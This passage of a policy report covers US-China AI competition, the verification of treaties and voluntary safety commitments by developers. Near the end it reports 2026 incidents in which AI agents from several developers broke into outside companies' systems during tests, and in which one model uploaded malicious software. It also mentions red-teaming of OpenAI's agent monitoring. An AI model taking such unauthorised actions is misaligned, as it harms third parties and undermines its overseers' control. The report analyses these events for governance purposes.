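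Huawei will struggle to catch up because it has too little of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which gives it about 200 times as much computing power in total. By 2028 the memory gap should shrink to 11 times, but the gap in computing power per gigabyte should grow to 9 times, which would leave Nvidia with about 100 times Huawei's total.

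American export policy could undo much of this. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028. Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers. A government that worries about safety rules eroding its lead should worry at least as much about these sales. The lead may also be temporary. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* expects China to have a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030, when China might make its own advanced chips and American developers might run short of electricity.

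Chinese models are much closer in ability to American ones than you would expect from the two countries' chips. The best open-weight models are Chinese. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as the leader among them in early December. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* estimates a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 on private ones, which are probably the better guide to ability because developers cannot prepare for them. Both estimates compare only models that outsiders can use, so they leave out any that developers in either country keep to themselves.

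Chinese developers can stay this close with so few chips partly because they learn from American developers. They read published American research, study released models and train their own models on the answers American models give. This weakens the argument that China would take the lead if American developers slowed down, because Chinese developers would then have less to copy.

### Whether China would show restraint

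The Chinese government already regulates its developers, in some ways more strictly than the American government. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register their algorithms and pass a security assessment if their services could influence public opinion. But officials use these rules largely to control political content, and the rules exempt models that companies don't offer to the public. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent misuse, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology that is already open source, so it would not restrict the model that attacked Firefox.

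China has taken part in international safety work. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) reports that China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 statement on AI safety by 28 countries and the EU, and joined safety dialogues with Washington while building its own standards and alliances. China also nominated an expert to the panel that advised on this year's *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.), but the panel's list of countries does not include the United States. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao Qian, writing for a Tsinghua University institute, calls AI safety one of the few areas where the two governments can still cooperate meaningfully.

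This evidence makes it hard to assume that China would refuse any agreement, particularly since a country that is behind has something to gain from a limit on the leader. It does not prove that China would slow down, because signing a declaration requires little of a country and Chinese developers have a strong commercial reason to catch up.

### How much time a lead buys

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, extends the racing model to two countries, a leader and a follower. The follower makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader. Diffusion slows as the gap closes, because there is less left to learn, so a leader that stops keeps its advantage for longer than the original gap suggests. In the simplest version,

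catch-up time = lead × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u,

where *u* is the speed of diffusion divided by the speed of the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. If diffusion supplies 80 percent of the follower's progress, *u* is 4 and the catch-up time is about twice the lead. A four-month lead would then last about eight months, and a nine-month lead about 18. Nobody has measured *u*. Gan chose its value to match forecasters' judgment that a follower six months behind would need a year to catch up.

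The leader could spend that time on safety research, repairing vulnerable software, protecting its models from theft, or negotiating. Using the AI Futures Project's pessimistic starting figures, Gan calculates that a race between the two countries has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The risk falls to 29 percent if the leader alone stops for 12 months and concentrates on safety, and to 27 percent if both countries stop for 12 months. A short agreement therefore adds little to what the leader could do alone. The benefit of an agreement is that it allows a longer pause. If both countries stopped for 24 months, the risk would fall to 7 percent, but the leader could not stop for that long alone without being overtaken.

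These figures depend on an assumption that many readers will reject. Gan assumes that the first country to finish developing AI that surpasses human scientists also ends the danger from the other country's program, for example by using its AI to defend against it. If the second country's program instead stays dangerous until it finishes too, the risk is 99 percent in a race, 94 percent if the leader pauses for a year, and 79 percent even if both pause for two years. In that case, the second country's safety research matters far more than which country finishes first.

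Gan's model also gives some support to people who fear acting alone. The common rule that worked best among American developers gives only 0.06 percent of computing power to capability research, and would let a foreign rival overtake them after about 14 months. To stay ahead, a country would need to devote at least 0.85 percent. A rule that slows development whenever the monthly risk gets too high would raise the global risk from 80 to 97 percent, because it holds the leader back late in the process, when AI models are most dangerous, and gives the follower time to reach the same point.

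A lead of several months leaves time for audits, incident reports and tests that take weeks, but not for an indefinite pause by one country. Better security can lengthen the lead. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader would extend its catch-up time from 12 months to about 15.

### What governments have agreed so far

The easiest form of coordination is a shared testing standard. If American, British and Chinese evaluators measured AI models' hacking ability the same way, each government could understand the others' results, and a developer would not have to repeat every test for every market. Sharing incident alerts is a little harder because they reveal weaknesses, but a country that learned how an AI agent had escaped abroad could check its own data centers for the same fault. Neither measure requires a government to slow its industry, so even rivals in a race could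 accept them.

Most of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is of this kind. French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced it on November 9, 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The declaration stayed open to new signatures, and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

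The signatories promise to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and share information about serious incidents. Developers also promise to keep the ability to shut down models they control, even during training and internal use, which the White House Accord does not mention.

The text sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk. It commits companies to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognized, but this requires little of a company whose government has no binding standards. Outside evaluation of models applies only "where appropriate". The governments may not have agreed on their priorities, since the French and Dutch versions list verification as an urgent priority and the Canadian version leaves it out.

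The missing signatures matter more. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that neither the United States nor China signed, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Google and Meta did not sign either. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak. Britain did sign, however, after refusing to sign the declaration of an earlier Paris summit in February 2025, partly because that text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance, as ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reported.

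Two weeks after the Paris Call, UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further, asking governments at a summit in Barbados on November 23 to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested that they start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to verify risks, and that AI companies should be as accountable as the makers of aircraft and medicines (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

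The UN secretary-general can propose a framework but cannot make any country join it. The UN's advantage is that both the United States and China are members. It also has a new scientific panel on AI that could give governments the same evidence.

Other proposals would set prohibitions. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 300 prominent figures support, asks governments to agree on risks that no country should take. Verified limits on training would go furthest by stopping developers from building models above a certain size or ability. They are the only form of coordination that would directly slow a race between countries, but also the hardest to check.

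### Verifying a limit on training

If the United States and China agreed to cap the number of operations used to train any one model, each government would want to check that developers on the other's territory were complying.

- **Chips.** Each side would declare how many advanced chips it has and where they are. Inspectors would count them and compare the total with factory records. Only a few companies can make such chips, so new ones are fairly easy to track. Existing ones are harder. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses its computing power without better information, and proposes that sellers identify their customers.
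- **Data centers.** Large ones need a lot of electricity and cooling, which satellites can help detect. Epoch AI estimated the capacity of Horinger partly from satellite images and its cooling equipment, without China's help.
- **Training runs.** A data center can use the same chips to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Inspectors would therefore need records of what the chips did. They could pick a random part of a declared training run, repeat it and see whether they got the same result.

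A cheater could build a small data center and hide it. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, 10,000 H100 chips would take about 290 days to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold. That gives inspectors and spies most of a year to notice roughly 14 megawatts of unexplained electricity use, a missing shipment of chips, or an engineer willing to talk. But if training needs fell by two-thirds each year, as in the earlier example, after three years the same cluster could match today's result in 11 days. The two sides would have to keep tightening the limit or also restrict research into more efficient methods, which needs only people and a modest number of chips.

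If inspectors found a discrepancy, the accused government could explain it or allow a closer inspection. If it refused, the other government could resume its own development, cut off chip exports or impose sanctions. These threats work only if they would remove the cheater's advantage before the cheater could use it.

Governments may also refuse to let inspectors in. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that revealing enough to prove compliance can make a country less safe. A record of everything a data center did could expose trade secrets and military work. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that monitoring is not too difficult and that the main obstacle is political. It may be right about counting chips and watching large data centers, but confirming what a chip has computed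 without learning the content is a much newer problem.

### When cheating would pay

Gan uses a model of a 36-month pause to work out how good monitoring has to be. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats and isn't caught in time gets 3.2, and its rival gets 0.6. Gan invented these values to illustrate the problem.

1. Inspectors discover a secret program at an average rate of *m* times per month. If the victim has *w* months to respond before the cheater catches up, they find it in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw).
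2. If they do, the victim restarts its own program and both countries race, so the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2.
3. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of discovery reaches 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32 percent. This requires *mw* to be at least 0.383.
4. Monitoring costs each country 27 × *m*. A country gains only 1.5 from cooperating, so it will refuse to pay for an *m* above 0.056.
5. The victim therefore needs at least 0.383 / 0.056, or about 6.9 months, to respond.

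A follower that began cheating at the start of the pause would take 12 months to catch up with the leader. But both countries keep buying chips during the pause, so a secret program that starts later moves faster. It would take 8.6 months if it started after one year and 5.7 months if it started after two. The agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months, even though neither country has broken it and the visible gap between them has not changed.

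| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The victim needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries also do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Cheaper monitoring is worth developing before anyone negotiates a treaty. China's shortage of chips also helps, because it slows China's progress in catching up with the United States. An agreement may be easier to reach while the United States is clearly ahead than after China has closed the gap.

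The example favors arms control in several ways. A 32 percent chance of discovery deters a government that calculates as Gan assumes, but a government that cheated anyway would go undetected about two times in three. To catch 90 percent of cheaters within 12 months, each country would have to pay about three and a half times what it gains from the agreement. Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm.

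The example assumes milder risks than AI Futures Project does. When Gan uses the 80 percent risk from a race, the leader would at first rather tolerate cheating than restart such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart it isn't believable. After six months of safety research, a race is survivable enough to make the threat believable, but by month 10.4 monitoring has become too expensive. If the risk at full speed is only 25 percent, the countries gain too little from cooperating, and cooperation fails almost immediately unless monitoring gets cheaper.

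AI Futures Project's own proposal, Plan A, describes a pause from 2035 to 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centers, and developers would train models only in audited ones. Five years is more than three times as long as the agreement lasts in Gan's main example. The two countries could make an agreement last longer by also limiting the growth of computing power, because that growth shortens the response time. Gan finds that if computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, cooperation would stop being worthwhile after 10.9 months instead of 18.9.

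### Deterrence without an agreement

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describes a way to restrain a rival that has not signed any agreement. If one state tried to gain a decisive advantage through AI, others would sabotage its projects. They might start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and bomb data centers if that failed. A state that expects such sabotage has less reason to race. Hendrycks and his coauthors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the major powers' situation.

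Deterrence does not require trust or a long negotiation, but AI improves a little every month, with no event as unmistakable as a nuclear attack to respond to. Each government would have to guess when a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, and a wrong guess could start a war between nuclear powers. A state could also spread its AI training across many sites or move it underground, which would make sabotage harder and bombing more tempting by comparison. The United States would be the most obvious target because it has the most advanced developers and the largest data centers.

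Hendrycks and his coauthors propose reducing these dangers by making the steps of escalation clear in advance and building data centers far from cities. Inspections would also help, because a government that can see what its rival is doing is less likely to attack out of fear. Deterrence may therefore be more useful as the penalty for breaking an agreement than as a replacement for one.

### A treaty that worked and one that failed

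The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 nuclear warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Each had more than 10,000 warheads at the time. The two governments exchanged detailed lists of their weapons, sent inspectors to each other's bases and promised not to hide missiles from satellites. Russia and the United States both met the limits by the end of 2001.

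The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government joined the convention and then secretly expanded its program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

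The difference was partly in the terms of the agreements and partly in what they covered. Missile silos are large and have one purpose, and hiding a few missiles would not have changed the balance between two countries with thousands. A biological laboratory can be small and can make vaccines as well as weapons, so even good inspectors might have missed violations. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections, partly because it doubted they would catch cheaters.

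Large data centers are as conspicuous as missile silos, so a limit on them could resemble START, the nuclear arms treaty. But the same chips have peaceful and dangerous uses, and research into better training methods is hard to monitor, like work in a biological laboratory. This favors a crude limit on something inspectors can count, such as data centers, over a precise ban on dangerous research. The blog Continuations proposes a "coarse but verifiable agreement" of this kind between the United States and China, which other countries could join.

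Gan draws another lesson from an American assessment of START's verification, which separated finding evidence of cheating from judging its importance and responding in time. A hidden missile would have taken years to matter, but under an AI agreement, all of these steps might have to happen within a few months.

### Speed, power and holdouts

START took nine years to negotiate, from 1982 to 1991, which would be far too slow for the 18-month takeoff in the AI Futures Project's scenario. But narrow agreements can be reached much faster. American, British and Soviet negotiators settled the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 in less than two weeks, after years of failed talks about a broader ban. They left out underground tests, which they could not verify without inspections, and banned the tests they could detect from a distance. Governments could do the same with AI by starting with incident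 alerts and a register of large data centers.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defense think tank, argues that China has a history of accepting the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding their obligations. American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, but nobody would enforce it against Chinese ones. This is a good reason to refuse an agreement that relies on promises, such as a Paris Call that China also signed. It is a weaker objection to an agreement that either side can leave as soon as the other turns inspectors away, because the United States would lose only the months it took to notice a violation.

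Developers could move to countries outside the agreement to avoid its rules. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, dealt with a similar problem by restricting trade in those chemicals with countries that did not join. An AI agreement could restrict chip sales in the same way, so that countries would have to accept inspections to buy them.

That would give enormous power to whoever controls the chips. Two governments could use safety as a pretext for keeping the most capable AI to themselves, and an inspectorate that watches every data center could also spy on companies and citizens. IFP, an American think tank, judges any policy for slowing AI research partly by whether it would systematically disadvantage more cautious countries or create a regulator that others are likely to misuse. An inspectorate that could only count chips and check training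 records would be less dangerous than one that could decide who may use AI. Poorer countries would also want something in return. At the Barbados summit, participants proposed shared regional pools of chips to give every country a basic level of computing power.

David Sacks makes the more practical objection that the White House Accord is better than waiting for a treaty. The Accord already covers five of the leading American developers, whereas neither Washington nor Beijing has even signed the Paris Call. But the United States can keep the Accord and still negotiate with China, and American developers that already accept outside audits could show inspectors how such checks work. The Accord cannot reassure China, though, because its audit reports go to the companies' own boards. It also does not bind Chinese developers, so until there is a treaty, its value depends on whether the American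 companies do what they promised.

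## Have developers kept their voluntary safety promises?

The leading American developers have made public safety promises since 2023. They have kept some and broken others. Outsiders can't judge many of them, because the promises are too vague or concern work that outsiders can't see. Companies have also withdrawn or rewritten several promises before a situation arose that would have tested them.

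### The White House commitments of 2023

The companies that came to Biden's White House in July 2023 made eight commitments:

1. Have their own staff and outsiders search models for dangerous abilities.
2. Share information about risks with governments and each other.
3. Protect unreleased model weights (the trained parameters) from theft.
4. Reward outsiders who report weaknesses.
5. Help people recognize AI-generated pictures and sound.
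6. Report publicly on what their models can and cannot do.
7. Research the risks of AI to society.
8. Use AI on major problems such as climate change and cancer.

Seven companies signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023, eight more signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered the same issues, so Trump's cancellation of Biden's executive order did not release them.

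Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments' wording. They answered each question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76 percent of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

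Companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI did best with 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 24, Google with 23 and Microsoft with 22, while Apple got four.

Every company reported on its models' capabilities, which also helps to market them. Companies that make image or audio models averaged 84 percent on labeling AI-generated content. The lowest scores were for protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero. The average for offering rewards for reporting weaknesses was 34 percent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the body that became CAISI. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for showing that they had given their safety teams real power, for example by including them in decisions to launch a model; OpenAI did not, although it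 had the highest overall score.

A company that scored zero on a commitment may still have kept it. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish information, and publishing details of how a developer guards its weights could help a thief. Some signatories hardly develop models. On the other hand, the researchers gave credit generously. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The 53 percent is therefore the share of promises with public evidence, and the share that companies kept could be higher or lower.

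Some of the promises were too vague to check. For instance, the companies promised to "advance privacy", but nobody can say what would count as failing to do so. The White House also gave no one the job of checking. After a year, journalists at *MIT Technology Review* tried to check by writing to the first seven companies, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the answers showed progress on testing and watermarking, but less on sharing information and reporting to the public.

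### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The next big set of promises was more precise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before a summit in France in early 2025, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. The text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), required each company to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be "intolerable" and to explain what it would do if a model reached one. "In the extreme", a company would not develop or deploy the model. Four more companies joined later.

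By November 2025, nine months after the French summit, eight of the twenty signatories had not published the safety framework they had promised, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had no framework at all: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices. These eight faced no penalty for breaking the promise. The other twelve kept it, including all six companies that later signed the White House Accord.

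The frameworks themselves are weak. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could do much better by copying each other. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

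Every company scored below 25 percent for stating how much risk it would accept. Most used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them. Under the Seoul text, it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Many companies therefore published the document they had promised without its most important part, thresholds that can be measured.

These scores cover only what companies wrote. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that it often remains unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks. At that time, Anthropic and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, had promised to hire outsiders to check their compliance.

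Anthropic has also reviewed its own compliance, and in October 2024 it listed four ways in which it had fallen short during its framework's first year. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then changed the framework accordingly, including by doubling the time allowed between tests to six months. Anthropic disclosed these lapses voluntarily, and a company that sets no deadlines has none to miss. A count of admitted lapses would therefore make the companies with the vaguest commitments look the most reliable.

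### Promises to stop

The most important promise in the Seoul text is the one not to build a model that is too dangerous. It is also the hardest to keep, and the leading developers have since weakened it.

Anthropic had made this promise before Seoul, in its first Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. That policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The next version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), still described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

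Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this in February 2026. The company now lists the safeguards it thinks the whole industry needs, but says that it cannot commit to following them alone. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, it argues, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An appendix sets out what Anthropic will still do:

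- If it has clear evidence that no rival will soon match its model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. This ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all its leading rivals can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
- If one rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford to copy, it will make "a significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

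Anthropic promises to delay when delaying would hurt it least. Its promises don't cover a situation where several developers are close together and at least one is careless, which is roughly the situation in 2026. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos within weeks, so even Anthropic's most striking lead would hardly have counted as one.

Anthropic's argument that pausing alone would make the world less safe has some merit, but it depends on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals. In Gan's racing model, where all developers are equally careful, one company's restraint lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 57 percent even if the others keep racing. A lone pause would increase the overall risk only if losing the company's safety research, or its influence on others, added more risk than the pause removed.

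People disagree about whether this broke a promise. Anthropic had always called its policy a living document, and the Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they give their reasons publicly, which Anthropic did. It also wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so no case is known in which the company refused a pause that the old policy required. But many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some have concluded that such commitments are worthless.

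The timing gives them some support. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that its models could automate entry-level AI research, which was one of its thresholds. Similarly, in May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its stricter security standard so that it no longer had to prevent theft by some kinds of insider. Eight days later, it released the first model to which it applied that standard. Neither case proves a bad motive, since a company learns most about a rule when it is about to apply it. But the public can place little reliance on a promise that a company can revise just before it becomes hard to keep.

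The new policy is stronger in other ways. It requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and to have outsiders review some of these reports. The reviewers may publish their criticisms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still includes the appendix on competitors.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) finds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, have weakened or dropped pledges to pause. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly.

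If every company may relax its safety standards when another does, one company relaxing them allows all the others to follow. Standards can slip even if nobody invokes such a clause because, as Stelling and colleagues note, several companies measure the risk of a new model against what rivals already offer. If each of ten successive releases adds 10 percent to the existing risk, each developer can call its own contribution small, but the total risk ends up 2.6 times as high (1.1¹⁰).

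At least one company kept a promise at great expense. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic lost a contract because it refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restriction, objecting to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. But between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed their earlier bans on military uses of their models.

### The latest ratings

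The Future of Life Institute had seven outside experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators, from the tests they run to the protection they give whistleblowers. The overall grades appeared in July 2026. Below they stand next to the experts' grades for each company's safety framework and its record on the Seoul promise:

| Company | Seoul promise to publish a framework | Grade for framework | Overall grade |
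|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Kept | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | Kept | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Kept | C | C |
| Meta | Kept | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Broken | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | D− | D− |
| xAI | Kept | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | F | F |
| Mistral | Broken | F | F |

xAI shows how little it can take to keep a promise. It published a framework, but the experts found that the framework names nobody with the authority to make decisions and no body to oversee them, and that nothing connects a breached threshold to the decision to release a model. In September xAI signed the Accord, and whether it creates the oversight that the pact calls for will be a good early test.

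The experts also found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests. Only OpenAI said when outside testing took place relative to its own use of a new model, and the outside testers finished only "after some period of broad internal use". The experts advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before it begins. Their evidence ran up to June 3, before the public knew about that summer's accidents.

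The Future of Life Institute, which issued these grades, has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its experts share its views, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes. The experts also had to take companies' official statements as true. Mistral told Axios that the method penalizes open-weight developers, whose customers add their own safeguards. That may be a fair complaint about Mistral's overall grade, but the company had promised in Seoul to publish a framework and did not. Stelling's team also ranked Anthropic first and found vague thresholds and weak oversight across the industry. This is only partly independent confirmation, because the Institute's grades for frameworks cover the same four areas of risk management as that team's scores.

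### Testing by the government

Since August 2026, the June executive order has let developers submit their most capable models for government tests before release. There appears to be no public list of the models submitted. By May, five developers, not including Meta, had testing agreements with CAISI, but an agreement does not show that any particular model was tested. Because the threshold for testing is classified, outsiders cannot tell which models a developer should have submitted.

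More is known about two cases from before the scheme began. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the government had asked for time to assess it, then released it to the public on July 9. The other case is the June export control order, which covered Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had to obey the order, and OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so their cooperation is weak evidence of what developers would do if the government only asked.

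### The break-ins of 2026

That summer, models from four of the five developers that later signed the Accord got into other organizations' computer systems during testing.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases involving its Claude models during security tests. The test instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. One model, Mythos 5, uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Anthropic's own analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), called the behavior misaligned because the models had dismissed signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide their actions. British government testers reported another case.

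Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked another company, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). In September Google confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies, according to the Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). At the end of that month all four developers signed the Accord, which covers such break-ins.

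It is unclear which earlier promise, if any, these accidents broke. In 2023 the companies promised to test their models for hacking ability, and several were running such tests when the models escaped. None of the eight White House commitments mentions keeping a test contained, so a developer could have kept all eight even if its model broke into a stranger's network.

OpenAI faces a more serious accusation. According to the *New York Times* report of September 29, the company's leaders dismissed safety warnings from staff months before the first break-in. The news broke while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was speaking at an event where the company presented products meant to act more independently. Basu reports that Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion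 from private investors at the time.

In October 2026, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* described gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents. The same month, OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors all evaluations and all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) of its most capable models.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

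On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts, which differ.

OpenAI calls the matter a "breach of trust". It says an investigation found that the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". A company that holds dangerous knowledge needs such rules, and OpenAI promised the White House in 2023 to guard against insider threats.

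The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

Nobody outside the company can decide between these accounts without seeing the investigation. METR's critical review appeared 13 days after the announcement, so OpenAI did not end all outside scrutiny. However, the experts who graded the companies for the Future of Life Institute had already found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta treated people who raise concerns in ways that did not match their published policies. Even if OpenAI is right about the three, other employees may now hesitate to tell an outside evaluator something awkward. That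 hesitation would harm voluntary oversight more than a government inspectorate, because an evaluator without legal powers relies on employees who are willing to talk.

### Is self-governance working?

Someone who trusts the companies can find plenty of support in these events. Anthropic disclosed four embarrassing cases and criticized its own models' conduct, although state incident-reporting laws may not have required it to. OpenAI let outsiders look for weaknesses in its monitoring and publish what they found, and it extended the monitoring. The companies agreed on new controls within about three months of the first break-in, probably faster than a regulator would have acted. In November, Anthropic delayed its next training run, though Amodei said no incident had prompted this.

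The same events also support the critics. The developers learned that their tests were not contained only after their models had reached other people's systems. If the *Times* report is right, OpenAI's staff expected problems and its executives could ignore them. Those executives would also have had to make any decision to stop testing until the problem was fixed, because CAISI cannot order a company to stop. American hacking law mainly targets intentional break-ins, and intent is hard to prove when a company's software broke in by accident. The June order against Anthropic concerned who could use its models, not how the company tested them.

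Both readings are right about part of the record. Under self-governance, companies have not prevented accidents but have learned from them fairly well, at least the companies that disclose them. This is a respectable result if accidents stay as small as those of 2026. It is little reassurance about a disaster that would leave nobody able to learn from it. Developers' promises to stop before building something too dangerous were meant for that case, and developers have weakened those promises the most.

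### What a comparison group would add

It is much harder to tell whether the promises changed what companies did. Companies test their models partly because customers and investors want them to. Researchers would need to compare companies that made a promise with similar ones that didn't, but almost every leading Western developer signed.

The table of ratings allows a crude comparison. On the Future of Life Institute's scale, which runs up to 4.3, the seven companies that signed in Seoul average 1.45 and the two that did not average 0.67, although Mistral, which signed, scored lowest of all. Both non-signatories are Chinese and work under different laws. The ratings also give credit for signing itself, so signatories would score slightly higher even if they did nothing else.

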